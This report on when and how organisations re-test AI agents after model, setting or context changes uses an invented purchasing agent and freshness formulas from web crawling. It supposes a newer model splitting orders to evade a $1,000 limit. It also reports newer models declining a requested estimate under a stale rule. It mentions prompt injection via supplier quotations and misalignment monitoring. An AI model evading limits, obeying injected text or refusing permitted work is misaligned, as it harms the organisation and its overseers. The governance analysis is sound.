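# Re-accepting AI agents when the model or the operating context changes

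## What is accepted when an organisation approves an AI agent

An AI agent is a system in which a language model chooses and carries out actions through tools, with some independence from its users. For example, an agent can file an expense claim, whereas a chatbot only answers questions about it. Because agents act, an organisation normally tests one before using it. Acceptance is the decision by a named person or body that the test results are good enough for the organisation to use the agent for a stated purpose under stated conditions. Re-acceptance means making that decision again on fresh evidence. Other fields call it revalidation, recertification or reauthorisation.

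AI agents and their surroundings change after acceptance. For example, a model provider releases a new version, a manager connects another database, or suppliers learn which phrases get a quotation approved. An organisation that renews approvals only on fixed dates can rely on evidence that predates these changes. It can instead renew approval when something changes, but then it has to know what it originally accepted, which includes much more than the model.

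### A purchasing agent

One example is a purchasing agent at a manufacturing company. The company, the agent and all figures about them are invented. Employees submit requests for items such as a monitor, a box of safety gloves or a software licence. The agent checks each request against company policy, approves those that comply and cost no more than $1,000, and refers the rest to a person.

The company accepted the agent on 1 March. The agent had two tools. One searched the policy library, and the other connected to the purchasing system, where the agent could read requests, record approvals and pass requests to a buyer. The agent ran on a pinned version of its model, which means the company requested the model by an identifier that, according to the provider, always refers to the same release. The alternative is an alias, a model name that the provider can point to a newer release without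 the customer changing anything.

### The parts of an agent

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, divides an agent in *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026) into the model, a harness (the instructions and guardrails the model works under), the tools, and the environment (which includes the files and systems the agent can reach). Liu (2026), in *Engineering and Governing the Agent Harness*, uses "harness" more broadly to mean all the software that gives the model its context, carries out its tool calls, tracks the task and lets the agent resume after an interruption.

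For re-acceptance a finer division works better, because different people change different parts. The provider supplies the model. The company picks the settings, such as how long the model reasons before it acts. Someone in the purchasing department wrote the instructions, the standing text that the model receives with every request. The tools determine which actions are possible, and the permissions set limits on those actions. Instructions and permissions are easy to confuse. A line of text telling the agent not to approve anything above $1,000 is an instruction, and the model may misread it or an attacker may get the model to ignore it. If the purchasing system itself rejects such approvals from the agent's account, that is a permission, and it works regardless of what the model does.

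The agent also depends on data, in this case the policy documents. Some agents have a memory, often in files that persist between tasks, and Liu warns that edits to these files can shape later behaviour. The purchasing agent keeps nothing between requests, which makes it simpler than many.

The last part of what is accepted is the level of human oversight. *Recursive Governance* (Narayanan and Nagaraj, 2026), a proposal for financial institutions, grades autonomy on five levels, from a person approving every action to nobody reviewing individual actions. The purchasing agent is closest to the fourth level, where exceptions go to a person and routine actions are not reviewed, although a buyer reads a sample of its approvals each week.

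### Why the evidence belongs to the combination

Several experiments suggest that a company can't take the model's published test scores on trust and check everything else separately.

*WildClawBench* (Ding, Dai and colleagues, 2026) tested four models in four harnesses on 60 long tasks, such as scheduling meetings from emailed instructions. MiMo V2 Pro, a model from Xiaomi, scored 29.9% in one harness and 48.1% in another. Moving GPT-5.4 from medium to high reasoning lowered its score from 52.6% to 45.0%, while the number of tasks that ran out of time rose from 7 to 15. Adding skills (reusable add-ons for particular kinds of work) raised the same model's overall score from 50.3% to 55.5%, but its score on tasks that involve coordinating with other people fell from 87.6% to 39.1%. The benchmark has only six such tasks, so the size of that fall is unreliable. Time limits also explain part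 of the gap between harnesses, since agents in the slowest one more often ran out of time before producing anything to grade, and a company that can wait longer might see a smaller gap.

Differences like these can change with the model. *Claw-SWE-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of coding tasks, compares seven harnesses across three models. One harness, nanobot, trailed the best one by 10.3 percentage points with Qwen 3.6-flash but by only 2.1 points with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. If an organisation switched between these two models, a correction for the harness's effect measured on the first would be wrong for the second.

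The largest effects come from ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of puzzle games whose rules the player has to discover. In OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games with the official harness, which discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest messages once the history grew too long. The score rose to 38.3% when OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised the history instead of cutting it.

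OpenAI was explaining a poor result by its own product, which is some reason for caution, but ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, has since found much the same with a later OpenAI model. Its *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a best score of 62.7% in the standard harness and 99.9% in one that preserves reasoning and condenses long histories. The effect of reasoning effort also depends on the harness. Raising the effort from low to maximum took Astra from 17.5% to 62.7% in the standard harness, but only from 98.0% to 98.6% in the other, where it had almost no room left to improve.

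Puzzle games and coding tasks differ greatly from purchase requests, and none of these experiments measured wrongful approvals, presumably a purchasing department's main worry. The sizes of the effects therefore don't carry over to purchasing, but results there probably also depend on the harness, settings and tools, so a test result describes the model together with them. Liu agrees and counts permissions, memory and recovery procedures among the things to evaluate. Anthropic makes a similar point about security, where a permissive tool or an exposed environment can undo the benefit of a well-trained model.

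The accepted configuration is the record of the model version, settings, instructions, tools, permissions and data sources that the acceptance covers. The operating context includes the agent's tasks, users, data, connected systems, volume of work, human oversight, applicable rules and known threats. Data is part of both. For example, the choice of which library the purchasing agent searches is part of the configuration, while the library's current contents are part of the context. A company can keep much of the configuration fixed, but it has far less control over the context.

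### Who accepts, and on what evidence

US federal agencies have a settled procedure for approving information systems. Under the *Risk Management Framework for Information Systems and Organizations* (2018), from the US standards institute NIST, an "authorizing official" grants a system its authorization to operate. The matching security control, which appears in Tenable's *Security Authorization*, defines this as a management decision in which a senior official explicitly accepts the risk to the organisation and to others. Engineers and testers only supply the evidence for that decision.

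A private company does not have to copy the procedure, but it does need to name the person responsible. *Toward Continuous Assurance for the Democratization of AI Agent Creation in Industry* (Levy and Berger, 2026) describes an agent that staff had built in the legal department of a major aerospace company. Once the agent was handling sensitive work, nobody could answer when asked how anyone would notice if it stopped working correctly, or who would get the alert.

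In January 2026, Singapore's government published a framework for organisations that deploy AI agents (MDDI, *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, 2026). It revised the framework on 20 May, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie (2026). The framework recommends dividing responsibility clearly among decision makers, product teams and security teams, according to a summary on the legal news site Mondaq. Another law firm, Mayer Brown (2026), says organisations should test task accuracy, policy compliance and robustness before deployment. For the purchasing agent, accuracy means deciding requests as an experienced buyer would, and compliance means staying within company rules and the $1,000 limit. Robustness includes resistance to prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that the agent reads. For example, a supplier might write into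 a quotation that a manager has already approved it.

How much testing is enough depends on how much damage the agent could do. Narayanan and Nagaraj propose a score for this:

R = 0.6 × (I × A) + 0.4 × T

Here, I is the maximum potential harm on a scale of 1 to 10, A is the degree of autonomy from 1 to 5, and T is a weighted count of tools, capped at 20. A tool that only reads internal data adds 0.5 to T, and a tool with irreversible effects adds 5. Agents that score 28.5 or more go into Tier 1 and undergo the strictest tests, including adversarial prompt injection. Those that score below 15.2 go into Tier 3 and need only a check on the distribution of their outputs.

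For the purchasing agent, A is 4, and T is 5.5 if approvals count as irreversible. If the head of purchasing rates the potential harm at 5, R is 14.2, which puts the agent in Tier 3. A rating of 6 raises R to 16.6 and moves the agent up to Tier 2, which has stricter tests. Because one point in one manager's rating can change the tier, it seems wise that Narayanan and Nagaraj also ask the chief risk officer or a delegate to countersign the rating. Their weights are design choices, and they have tried the scheme only in a simulation of 17 agents.

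### The acceptance record

A company cannot check whether an agent still matches what it accepted unless it recorded what that was. Good records may be uncommon. A Gulf News opinion article reports a survey of more than 800 leaders in IT and in governance, risk and compliance, in which only 34% said their organisation keeps a formal inventory of AI models. The writer's firm commissioned the survey, and an inventory of models contains much less information than a record of agents would.

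In Narayanan and Nagaraj's scheme, software automatically collects the technical entries: the provider, the model identifier and version, the tools, the other systems the agent depends on, and a hash of the instructions, a short fingerprint that changes when anyone edits the text. Levy and Berger add entries that only people can supply: an owner, the intended task, how critical it is, and some examples of success. Liu would also document how the harness condenses long histories and handles interruptions, details that the ARC-AGI-3 scores suggest are important. The record should also list what the tests left out.

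For the purchasing agent the record might look like this:

| Entry | Purchasing agent |
|---|---|
| Decision | Accepted by the finance director on 1 March |
| Owner | Head of purchasing |
| Purpose | Check staff requests against policy, approve up to $1,000, refer the rest to a person |
| Model and settings | One pinned version, medium reasoning effort |
| Instructions | Version 1, with its hash |
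| Tools and permissions | Policy search (read only); purchasing system (read, approve up to $1,000, refer) |
| Data and memory | Purchasing policy library; no memory between requests |
| Operating context | About 200 requests a week from head-office staff; a buyer reads 20 approvals a week |
| Evidence | 388 of 400 past requests decided correctly (pass mark 380); 50 requests with hidden instructions, none of which the agent obeyed |
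| Not tested | Requests in languages other than English |
| Review starts | On 1 March next year; when any entry above changes; when the buyer overturns more than 2 of the 20 approvals in a week |
| During a review | A buyer approves every request |
| Acceptance lapses | If the review finds a material change, or takes longer than 10 working days |

Each item in the "Review starts" row is a trigger, meaning an observable event or measurement that, under a rule written in advance, starts a review of the acceptance. A change is material if its size or kind means that the old evidence no longer supports the acceptance. When a trigger occurs, the finance director decides whether the change is material. She may conclude that a corrected spelling mistake in the instructions makes no difference, note the reason and let the acceptance stand. If she finds the change material, the acceptance lapses,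 and the company must accept the agent again or stop using it.

The organisation chooses separately what the agent may do in the meantime. Narayanan and Nagaraj take a strict approach in which an agent cannot run without validated status in the inventory, and a new version of the underlying model suspends that status at once. Levy and Berger scale the response to the stakes. The owner of a minor agent only receives a notice, whereas a failed check on an agent in regular operational use goes to an administrator and may restrict the agent's use until someone fixes the fault.

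### Timing re-acceptance by date, event or measurement

An organisation that re-accepts agents on a schedule sets the date of the next decision when it makes the current one. It will decide on the purchasing agent again on 1 March next year, whether or not anything has changed.

An organisation that reviews by event watches the configuration and the context for changes. A new model version, a third tool or a higher approval limit would each start a review of the purchasing agent, whenever it happened. US federal guidance, as quoted by the software company Rise8, recognises both approaches and calls them "time-driven" and "event-driven" reauthorization.

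With continuous measurement, the company instead tracks the agent's results and begins a review when a figure crosses a preset threshold, even if nobody knows of a change that could explain it. This can catch drift, which is movement in an agent's behaviour or results over time, whether or not a recorded change accounts for it. For the purchasing agent, the figure is the number of approvals that the buyer overturns each week.

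A periodic check is a test that the company runs on a set day, whether or not anyone has noticed a change. It differs from re-acceptance by date because it only produces evidence, and a passing result may require no new decision. Levy and Berger would run the same checks both on a schedule and after relevant changes. Narayanan and Nagaraj also combine scheduled and change-triggered checks. Their software scans an agent's configuration after every edit and at regular intervals, and it queries the provider for the current model version hourly for Tier 1 agents, daily for Tier 2 and weekly for Tier 3.

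## How a fixed calendar leaves changed agents running untested

Suppose the only trigger in the purchasing agent's record were a date, 1 March next year. After any material change before then, employees would be relying on a configuration the company had never tested. A formula from research on search engines estimates how long this would last, based on how often material changes occur and how far apart the reviews are.

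### The share of time without valid evidence

Let L be the average number of material changes a year and T the number of years between reviews. Assume that a change is equally likely on every day, however long ago the last one happened, and that each review tests whatever is running that day and takes no time.

For the purchasing agent, let L be 4 changes a year. This figure is invented but plausible for a company that adopts new models quickly, since Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 two months after Opus 5, according to Thoughtworks' *When the best model stops being the best*. The chance of a change on any one day is then about 4 in 365, or 1.1%, and the chance of no change is 98.9%. Multiplying together 365 of these daily chances of no change gives the chance of a whole year without a change, about 1.8%. If the slices of time are much shorter than a day, the product becomes exp(-LT),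 or e (about 2.718) raised to the power -LT, which is the chance that nothing changes between one review and the next.

The same reasoning gives the chance that the agent is still in its tested state on any day in between. It is 72% after 30 days, 37% after three months, 14% after six months and 2% after a year. The average of these chances over every day between two reviews is the share of time that the agent can be expected to spend on the tested configuration. That average is (1 - exp(-LT))/(LT), so the untested share U is:

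U = 1 - (1 - exp(-LT))/(LT)

With annual reviews, U, the share of the year the agent runs untested, is about 75%, because the first change comes after three months on average and the agent isn't tested again until the following March. At 200 requests a week, the agent would decide roughly 7,800 of the year's 10,400 requests in an untested configuration.

Cho and Garcia-Molina derived this formula in *Synchronizing a Database to Improve Freshness* (2000) for search engines, which store copies of web pages and revisit the pages to update them. A copy goes out of date when the page changes, much as test evidence does when an agent changes. They found that if a search engine visits each page as often as it changes on average, 37% of the copies are still out of date at any time, because some intervals between visits contain several changes and others none, and the next visit usually comes some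 time after a change. Keeping 80% of the copies current takes about two visits for every change.

Safety engineers do the same calculation for equipment that can fail without anyone noticing. *Calculation of PFD using RBD*, by Lundteigen and Rausand, gives the example of a component that fails on average twice in a million hours. A yearly test would find it working for about 56 years before the first failure. The formula implies that the component has an undetected failure less than 1% of the time, or about three days a year. Annual tests work well for such equipment, but the purchasing agent changes more than 200 times as often as this component fails.

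### What shorter intervals cost

The company could review the agent more often. The table shows what this would achieve with four material changes a year.

| Review interval | Reviews a year | Time on an untested configuration | Reviews that find nothing changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annual | 1 | 75% | 2% |
| Quarterly | 4 | 37% | 37% |
| Monthly | 12 | 15% | 72% |
| Weekly | 52 | 4% | 93% |

Monthly reviews would cut the untested time to 15%, but eight or nine of the twelve would find nothing new. Getting below 5% would take about 39 reviews a year, and nine in ten would find nothing new. When reviews are much more frequent than changes, the untested share U is roughly LT/2, so halving it takes twice as many reviews, and no number of reviews reduces it to zero.

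Search engines have the same problem. Busa-Fekete, Zimmert and colleagues (2025), in *A Scalable Crawling Algorithm Utilizing Noisy Change-Indicating Signals*, cite an estimate that up to 53% of major search engines' crawling traffic goes to pages that have not changed. A wasted page visit costs very little, but testing an agent can be expensive. Chen, Rabanser and colleagues, in *Emerging trends in AI agent evaluation*, report that several agents cost tens of thousands of dollars in credits to evaluate on the ExploitBench benchmark, not counting engineering work. The purchasing agent's 450 test requests would presumably cost far less to run, although someone still has to judge the doubtful decisions.

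A company could look for the review interval that minimises its total cost, as *An Optimal Trade-off between Content Freshness and Refresh Cost* (2010) does for web content. If each review and each untested day has a fixed cost, and reviews are frequent enough for the LT/2 approximation to hold, the cheapest interval is the one at which the company still loses as much to untested days each year as it spends on reviews.

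Fixed review dates work even less well when a company has several agents and can do only a limited number of reviews. Cho and Garcia-Molina calculated how best to divide five visits a day among five web pages that change between one and five times a day. The plan that keeps the most stored copies current never visits the page that changes five times, because the new copy would soon be out of date again. For a company with five agents, the equivalent plan would never review the agent that changes fastest.

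This neglect results partly from the plan's objective. Li, Cline and Loguinov (2016) show in *On Sample-Path Staleness in Lazy Data Replication* that the neglect disappears if the planner minimises the number of changes the copies missed. Under that rule, a page that changes four times as often as an equally popular one gets twice as many visits. A company would also want to give more weight to agents that could do more harm.

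### Testing each change before it goes live

The company could instead require a test before each known change goes live. With four changes a year, it would carry out four reviews on average, the same number as under the quarterly calendar. No review would be wasted, and known changes would never leave the agent running untested, whereas under quarterly reviews it runs untested 37% of the time.

Testing after each change would also make the results easier to interpret. An annual review comes after four changes on average, and if the agent fails, the company has to work out which of them is responsible. The company will also have run some of the intermediate configurations without testing them.

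This only works for changes the company can delay. It can hold back a new model version or a third tool, but it can't stop suppliers from learning which phrases get a quotation approved. If the test has to follow the change, the agent counts as untested while the test runs. Four two-week reviews would add up to about 15% of the year, the same as under monthly reviews. Under the company's own record, a buyer approves every request during a review, which protects the company but takes up the buyer's time.

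A fixed calendar does make the workload predictable. If changes arrive at random and average four a year, about one year in 20 will bring eight or more, and testers may not be able to keep up. Busa-Fekete and colleagues designed their crawling schedule to keep the total number of visits constant for a similar reason, since a crawler with an uneven workload needs enough capacity for its busiest moments.

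### When the assumptions fail

Changes to an agent may not arrive at random. Cho and Garcia-Molina tested the assumption of random arrival on web pages by visiting about 720,000 of them every day for four months, and the intervals between changes matched it well. Li and colleagues object that the match came from pooling many pages, which can produce a random-looking pattern even if no single page changes at random. An agent's changes also come from several sources, including the model provider, the purchasing department and the company's IT staff. That makes random arrival somewhat more plausible, though a handful of sources may be too few to produce this pattern.

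If changes cluster, the random-arrival formula overstates the untested time. Li and colleagues studied the Wikipedia article on George W. Bush, which had 44,296 edits in ten years, many of them in bursts. Under the formula, keeping a copy out of date no more than 20% of the time takes 95 downloads a day, but 8 are enough. Suppose the purchasing agent's changes come in bursts of four within a few days, and the bursts arrive at random, averaging one a year. The agent then runs with untested changes about 37% of the time under annual reviews and about 12% under quarterly reviews, but at 78% of the quarterly reviews nothing has changed since the last one. A company that tests changes before they go live could test all four together.

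The reverse can happen when changes also follow a calendar. Evenly spaced checks are the best schedule for someone who knows nothing about when changes will come, but Li and colleagues warn that such checks can synchronize with the changes. If the company reviews the agent on the first day of each quarter and the purchasing department revises the instructions on the second, the agent runs untested almost all the time, rather than the 37% of the time that the formula gives.

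Many changes do little harm. L counts only material changes, so if three of the four turn out not to matter, L is 1 and annual reviews leave the agent untested 37% of the time. The company still has four changes to assess, however, because it usually has to examine a change to find out whether it matters. An untested agent also isn't necessarily worse. A new model version might decide requests more accurately than the old one, and the old version's test results remain some evidence about a similar successor. U measures how long the company relies on evidence about a different configuration, and the harm could range from none to serious.

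The comparison above covered only known changes. Suppose the company notices three out of four material changes, and each test covers everything running at the time. The agent is then untested 25% of the time, whenever nobody noticed the latest change. Three reviews a year on fixed dates would leave it untested about 45% of the time. Under these assumptions, triggered tests always do better than the same number of dated reviews, but the advantage almost vanishes if the company notices only one change in four.

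Notices about changes can be unreliable. Busa-Fekete and colleagues checked the notices that websites publish about their own changes, using pages for which earlier researchers had assumed perfect notices. The notices missed more than half of the changes, and more than four in five notices did not correspond to any change, partly because websites and search engines disagree about what counts as a change, such as a corrected typing error. The best schedule that Busa-Fekete and colleagues found uses both the notices and the time since the last visit. A company that can miss changes likewise has a reason to keep some periodic checks.

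### Why an old pass can mislead

A company that misses a review knows that it lacks evidence, so it can postpone a decision or ask the buyer to read more approvals in the meantime. After a passed review, it has no obvious reason to do either. Six months after the purchasing agent passes its annual review, the record still shows a pass, but the chance that the result still describes the running agent is 14%.

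The Gulf News article makes this argument with a similar example, an agent that reviews purchasing requests and recommends exceptions for a person to approve. If the company later lets the agent approve some exceptions itself, the earlier result still describes the test accurately but no longer shows whether the controls work. A failed test draws attention, whereas a pass encourages people to move on. Lundteigen and Rausand similarly distinguish downtime that operators know about from downtime that nobody has discovered. Operators can shut down the equipment or arrange other protection only when they know about the downtime.

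A small simulation by Schoenegger, Carlson and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable Semantics for Agent-to-Agent Communication*, shows the effect. Two simulated agents labelled events with six colour words, and a test certified the words on which they rarely contradicted each other. The researchers then introduced drift in how the agents used the words. While the list of certified words stayed frozen, disagreement on those words rose from 2.2% to 4.6%, and nothing in the old certificates showed that usage had changed. Retesting removed the word that had drifted and brought disagreement back to about 2%. The size of the effect means little here, because labelling events with colour words is very different from approving purchases. Schoenegger and colleagues conclude that how often to recertify depends on how fast the models and their context change.

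Insurers face a similar problem, because they traditionally assess a risk when a policy begins and again at renewal. Mondaq's *Why Continuous Monitoring Will Define AI Insurance* argues that this fails for AI systems, because their behaviour may change within a week of the policy starting. It recommends that insurers look at continuous monitoring, including how a customer controls updates.

Bill English, chief information officer and chief AI officer at the inspector general's office of the General Services Administration, a US federal agency, made much the same case at a Washington conference in July 2026, MeriTalk reported. He said AI was changing too quickly for agencies to rely on annual security assessments alone. He was speaking about AI systems in general and gave no measurements. He did not propose dropping the annual assessments, but said an agency that has no other security assessment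 is "in trouble".

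## Model updates that the provider announces

An announced update is the easiest kind of change to act on, because the provider usually names the model and often gives a date. The company with the purchasing agent can test the new version before employees depend on it. In 2026, some customers had six months' notice, while others learned of a change on the day it happened.

### New versions and how often they arrive

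A new version that customers must request by name doesn't affect an agent pinned to an older one. The company reads about the new version in the release notes and can compare it with the old one for as long as the provider offers both.

Providers announce new models often. OpenAI replaced its leading model about every nine weeks between March and November 2026. Its *Changelog* lists GPT-5.4 on 5 March, GPT-5.5 on 24 April, GPT-5.6 Sol on 9 July, GPT-6 Astra on 3 September and GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November. Google released four versions of its Flash model between 19 May and 2 September.

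A company that adopted each of those OpenAI models on release would change models 5.7 times a year, compared with the four material changes assumed earlier for the purchasing agent. If every switch were material and came at a random time, annual reviews would leave the agent untested about 82% of the time. Few companies need every release, and pinning a version lets them skip most.

### Aliases that move

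A company that uses a model alias gets new versions whether or not it has tested them. OpenAI's alias "chat-latest" points to a model that ChatGPT currently uses. OpenAI introduced the alias on 5 May 2026 and had updated it five times by 24 November, announcing each update in the changelog the same day. OpenAI recommends other models for business use.

Google promises two weeks' notice by email before it changes the model behind a "latest" alias, which may point to a stable, preview or experimental release. However, customers can't necessarily test the new model during those two weeks. On 19 May Google released Gemini 3.5 Flash and switched such an alias to it the same day. The release notes list no earlier preview, so customers probably couldn't test the model before their agents were using it.

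OpenAI handled an update to some of its audio models better in December 2025. It released the new versions under names that included a date, then pointed the undated names to them four weeks later. It also told customers which dated names still led to the old versions. Customers could test a new version before the switch and go back to the old one if they were dissatisfied.

A model's name doesn't always show whether it is an alias. In May 2026 Google Cloud listed "gemini-2.5-pro" both as an automatically updated alias and as the stable version behind it. The acceptance record should therefore state both the name and what the provider promises about it.

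Model services commonly return a model identifier with each response. If the identifier gives the exact version, the company can log it and compare it with the record to detect when an alias has switched to a different version. A matching identifier doesn't rule out changes made to the model under the same name.

### Retirements that force a change

A provider that retires a model sets a deadline for every customer still using it. The table compares the notice that OpenAI, Anthropic (in *Model deprecations*) and Google promise with the notice they gave in recent cases.

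| Provider | Promised notice | Recent retirement | Notice given |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 6 months for generally available models, 3 for specialised variants, as little as 2 weeks for previews | GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, 14 January 2027 | 3 months |
| Anthropic | At least 60 days for publicly released models | Claude Opus 4.5, 22 January 2027 | 60 days |
| Google | At least 2 weeks for previews | Gemini 3 Pro Preview, 9 March 2026 | 11 days |

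OpenAI reserves the right to give less notice for safety or compliance reasons, but it gives no reason for the shorter notice on GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. Someone complained on OpenAI's developer forum that the shutdown comes "without required notice". Anthropic has kept to its minimum notice period but now rarely gives much more. Its two notices in the first half of 2025 gave about six months, and every notice since December 2025 has given between 60 and 62 days. The notice period for Claude Opus 4.5 runs from 23 November to 22 January, which includes the Christmas holidays.

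What happens after the deadline matters at least as much as the notice. When Anthropic retires a model, API requests for it fail. The purchasing agent would stop, employees would complain, and a buyer would have to decide their purchase requests, but no untested model would approve any of them.

Google sometimes redirects requests instead. On 8 October 2026, it announced that it was sending requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash, then eight weeks old, to Gemini 3.8 Flash. Google's release notes contain no earlier warning, though it may have emailed customers. An agent that requested 3.7 by name would have kept working, but on a model that nobody at the company using the agent had accepted. Google says only that stable models "usually don't change", so a stable Gemini name is not a pinned version as defined here.

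Google gave more warning about Gemini 2.5 Pro. According to Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes*, which republishes Google's announcements, Google said on 2 November that it would redirect requests for that model to Gemini 3.8 Flash from 1 December. Six weeks before that announcement, Google had told customers that the 2.5 models were not deprecated.

Companies that buy a model through another platform must also follow that platform's dates. Snowflake's *Cortex model deprecations for May 2026* lists 1 May as the last date for Claude Opus 4 on its data platform, more than six weeks before Anthropic's own date. DigitalOcean, a hosting company, emails customers 14 days before it retires a model, though it may adjust this notice period for models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Change Radar's *OpenAI API Changes & Updates*, a third-party tracker, reports that Microsoft listed 31 March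 2026 as the retirement date for standard GPT-4o deployments on its Azure cloud, with an automatic upgrade. OpenAI itself will offer that model until January 2027.

A provider's own pages can be inconsistent about when a model will shut down. In the forum post *Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite retirement date*, a customer reports finding no shutdown date for the model on one Google page and 20 October 2026 on another.

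Some of this monitoring is easy to automate. OpenAI's machine-readable list of models includes any shutdown dates, so a short program could check every agent's model each morning. Anthropic lets customers export their usage by model, which helps a company find forgotten agents that still call a retiring version. It emails customers who actively use a retiring model through its own service, but tells those on cloud platforms to check the dates themselves.

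### Changed defaults and settings

A company that doesn't specify a model can also get a different one when the provider changes the default. Google runs Antigravity, a general-purpose agent that customers can build on. On 12 November 2026, Google released Gemini 4 Hydrogen and made it Antigravity's default model, according to Releasebot. Two months earlier, Google had replaced the agent's built-in tools. The old version rewrote the whole file to make an edit, while the new one replaces selected lines. Customers had 18 days to move before the old version shut down.

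Defaults for individual settings change too. OpenAI set the default reasoning effort to medium for GPT-5, none for GPT-5.1, and medium again for GPT-5.5. If a company left the setting blank, its agent's reasoning effort would have changed twice without the company editing anything. The benchmark results above suggest that reasoning effort can matter a lot.

Specifying every setting prevents most such surprises, but only if the new model still accepts those settings. GPT-6 Astra, for example, does not offer reasoning effort "none". Some companies set a low "temperature", which reduces the random variation in a model's answers. Anthropic removed that control from its October 2026 interface, Astra doesn't support custom values, and Google has deprecated it. A company that relied on a low temperature for consistent decisions would have to find out whether the new model is consistent enough without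 it.

A provider's safety checks can also affect an agent's work. With GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI introduced monitoring that checks for signs of misalignment while an agent works and can stop a conversation for review. If the purchasing agent were stopped halfway through a request for six monitors, it might have approved some of them without referring the rest. The company would need to know how its own software handles a partly completed request.

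### A newer model can be worse in some respects

An acceptance covers particular behaviours. Some of these can get worse in a new version, even though providers usually present it as an improvement and it may be better on average.

Suppose the purchasing agent's new model judges ordinary requests more accurately than the old one, but is also more likely to split an $1,800 order into two approvals that each fit under the $1,000 limit. Testing it on the 400 past requests would show the improvement but might well not reveal the splitting. The company should therefore also test the new model on requests that create an incentive to work around a limit.

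OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, which it called its most capable model, together with the misalignment monitoring. OpenAI apparently doesn't assume that a more capable model will behave well, and its customers shouldn't either. Releasing the two together doesn't show that Astra behaves worse than its predecessors.

### Instructions written for the old model

The company's own instructions may also work differently with a new model. In *Lessons Outlive Their Failures*, Hassanzadeh Aliabadi (2026) studied this in a repository of his personal records that several AI agents edited every day. Over six weeks he recorded 118 failures. He fixed 23 by adding or editing written rules and 38 with software, such as checks that reject a faulty edit.

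He then recreated the situations behind five past failures and gave each task to Claude Sonnet 5.5, three times with the relevant fix and three times without it. The agent completed four of the five tasks. In three of those four, the old failure didn't occur even without the fix. In the fourth, the fix was an automatic check. The agent left outdated counts in the documentation in all three runs without the check, and in neither of the two runs it completed with it.

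This is weak evidence that newer models make old rules unnecessary. Only one of the three tasks without failures involved removing a written rule. In another, a written ban on the same mistake stayed in place, and in the third, the agent never attempted the dangerous command that the fix would have blocked. An occasional failure could easily not appear in three runs. The original failures had also occurred with other models, including Claude Opus, so the difference might not come from the upgrade.

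The fifth task shows a different risk. The agent had to estimate how long a job would take, but the repository contained a rule to stop and ask before doing non-essential work when a deadline was near. The rule seemed to apply because the old files contained deadlines that now looked imminent. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did the task anyway in all six runs, while Sonnet 5 and Sonnet 5.5 each declined in all six. The newer models arguably followed the instructions better, but anyone who relied on getting an estimate would have experienced the upgrade as a regression.

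Something similar could happen to the purchasing agent. Suppose its instructions are to refer "unusual" requests to a buyer, and the old model rarely refers any. A successor that follows this instruction more strictly might refer half of all requests. That many referrals could overwhelm the buyer, even if each one is defensible.

Hassanzadeh Aliabadi recommends recording which model version prompted each rule and setting a date to retest it. His 30 main test runs took ten minutes and would have cost about $3.55 at standard prices, so a company could afford to try a new model with and without its older rules. The company should be slower to remove limits on what the agent can do. Keeping the $1,000 cap in the purchasing system is almost no burden, and a few successful runs provide little evidence about rare failures.

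### What pinning buys

Pinning lets the company choose, within limits, when to change models, and lets it compare both versions on the same work. OpenAI advises customers to run representative requests on both before switching. The company could test the new model on the same 400 past requests and 50 requests with hidden instructions from the original acceptance test, while the agent keeps running on the old one.

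A pinned version typically lasts 12 to 18 months. GPT-5.4 nano came out in March 2026 and shuts down in April 2027, and GPT-5 lasts 16 months. Anthropic says it won't retire Claude Opus 5.5 before 22 September 2027, a year after release. A company that stays on each version until its retirement has to change models about once a year, compared with nearly six times a year if it followed every leading OpenAI release. Because the provider announces retirements in advance, the company can also test before each change.

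Pinning only postpones re-acceptance, though, and waiting makes the eventual change larger. OpenAI recommends replacing GPT-5 with GPT-6.1 Sol, which is several generations later. According to Releasebot, customers moving from Gemini 2.5 Pro to Gemini 3.8 Flash face simultaneous changes to tool calls, reasoning settings and sampling controls. As with annual reviews, a test that fails after so many changes has several possible causes, and the company must find the right one before the shutdown date.

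A provider can also change what it runs under a fixed model name. On 25 September 2026, three days after releasing GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, OpenAI fixed a fault that had impaired how they interpreted images. It advised customers who use images to rerun their evaluations. If a company had tested GPT-6 Sol on photographed receipts on 23 September, its results would have come from the faulty version, even though the model's name didn't change.

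It therefore makes sense to start testing a likely successor well before the retirement notice arrives. The provider could easily retire the purchasing agent's pinned model before the scheduled review next March.

### What a contract should require

Many companies buy an agent as part of a software product, so the vendor chooses the model. Legal 500's *Managing AI After Approval* (2026) warns that the vendor may replace the model after the customer has approved the product, and that existing contracts may not give the customer adequate notice or a meaningful right to assess the change.

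A useful clause would require the vendor to announce retirements and any other planned change to the model, its default settings, its built-in tools or the safety checks around it, and to send the notice to an address that someone reads. The vendor should also promise that a request for a retired version will fail. Otherwise the customer could receive an untested replacement while its own records still show the accepted model.

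The most important period is the overlap, when the customer can use both versions by name. It should begin when the new version becomes available for testing, which may be later than the notice. The purchasing company allows 10 working days for a review. If the first test fails, it may need another 10 to correct the instructions and retest, and it would be prudent to keep the old version available for the first four weeks of normal use. That adds up to eight weeks. Two weeks would cover only the first review, and even Anthropic's 60 days would leave only a few days to spare.

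Vendors will reasonably want an exception for urgent security fixes. The contract could let them apply these fixes immediately if they tell the purchasing company the same day, and the company could have a buyer approve every request until it has tested the fix. Legal 500 also recommends keeping each change notice with the review decision that followed, which would later show why the company kept an earlier acceptance in force.

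A small customer on a provider's standard terms may be unable to negotiate any of this. It can still prefer providers that reject requests to retired models instead of redirecting them to other models, and check how much notice providers have given in the past. OpenAI may sell some customers dedicated capacity that keeps a model available after its public shutdown.

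## Detecting model changes that nobody announces

Release notes and contracts only help with changes that a provider knows about and chooses to report. A model can start behaving differently under the same name because the provider quietly replaced it, ran it more cheaply or made a mistake. The purchasing company can't inspect the provider's servers, so it has to infer these changes from the model's answers.

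### How a model changes under the same name

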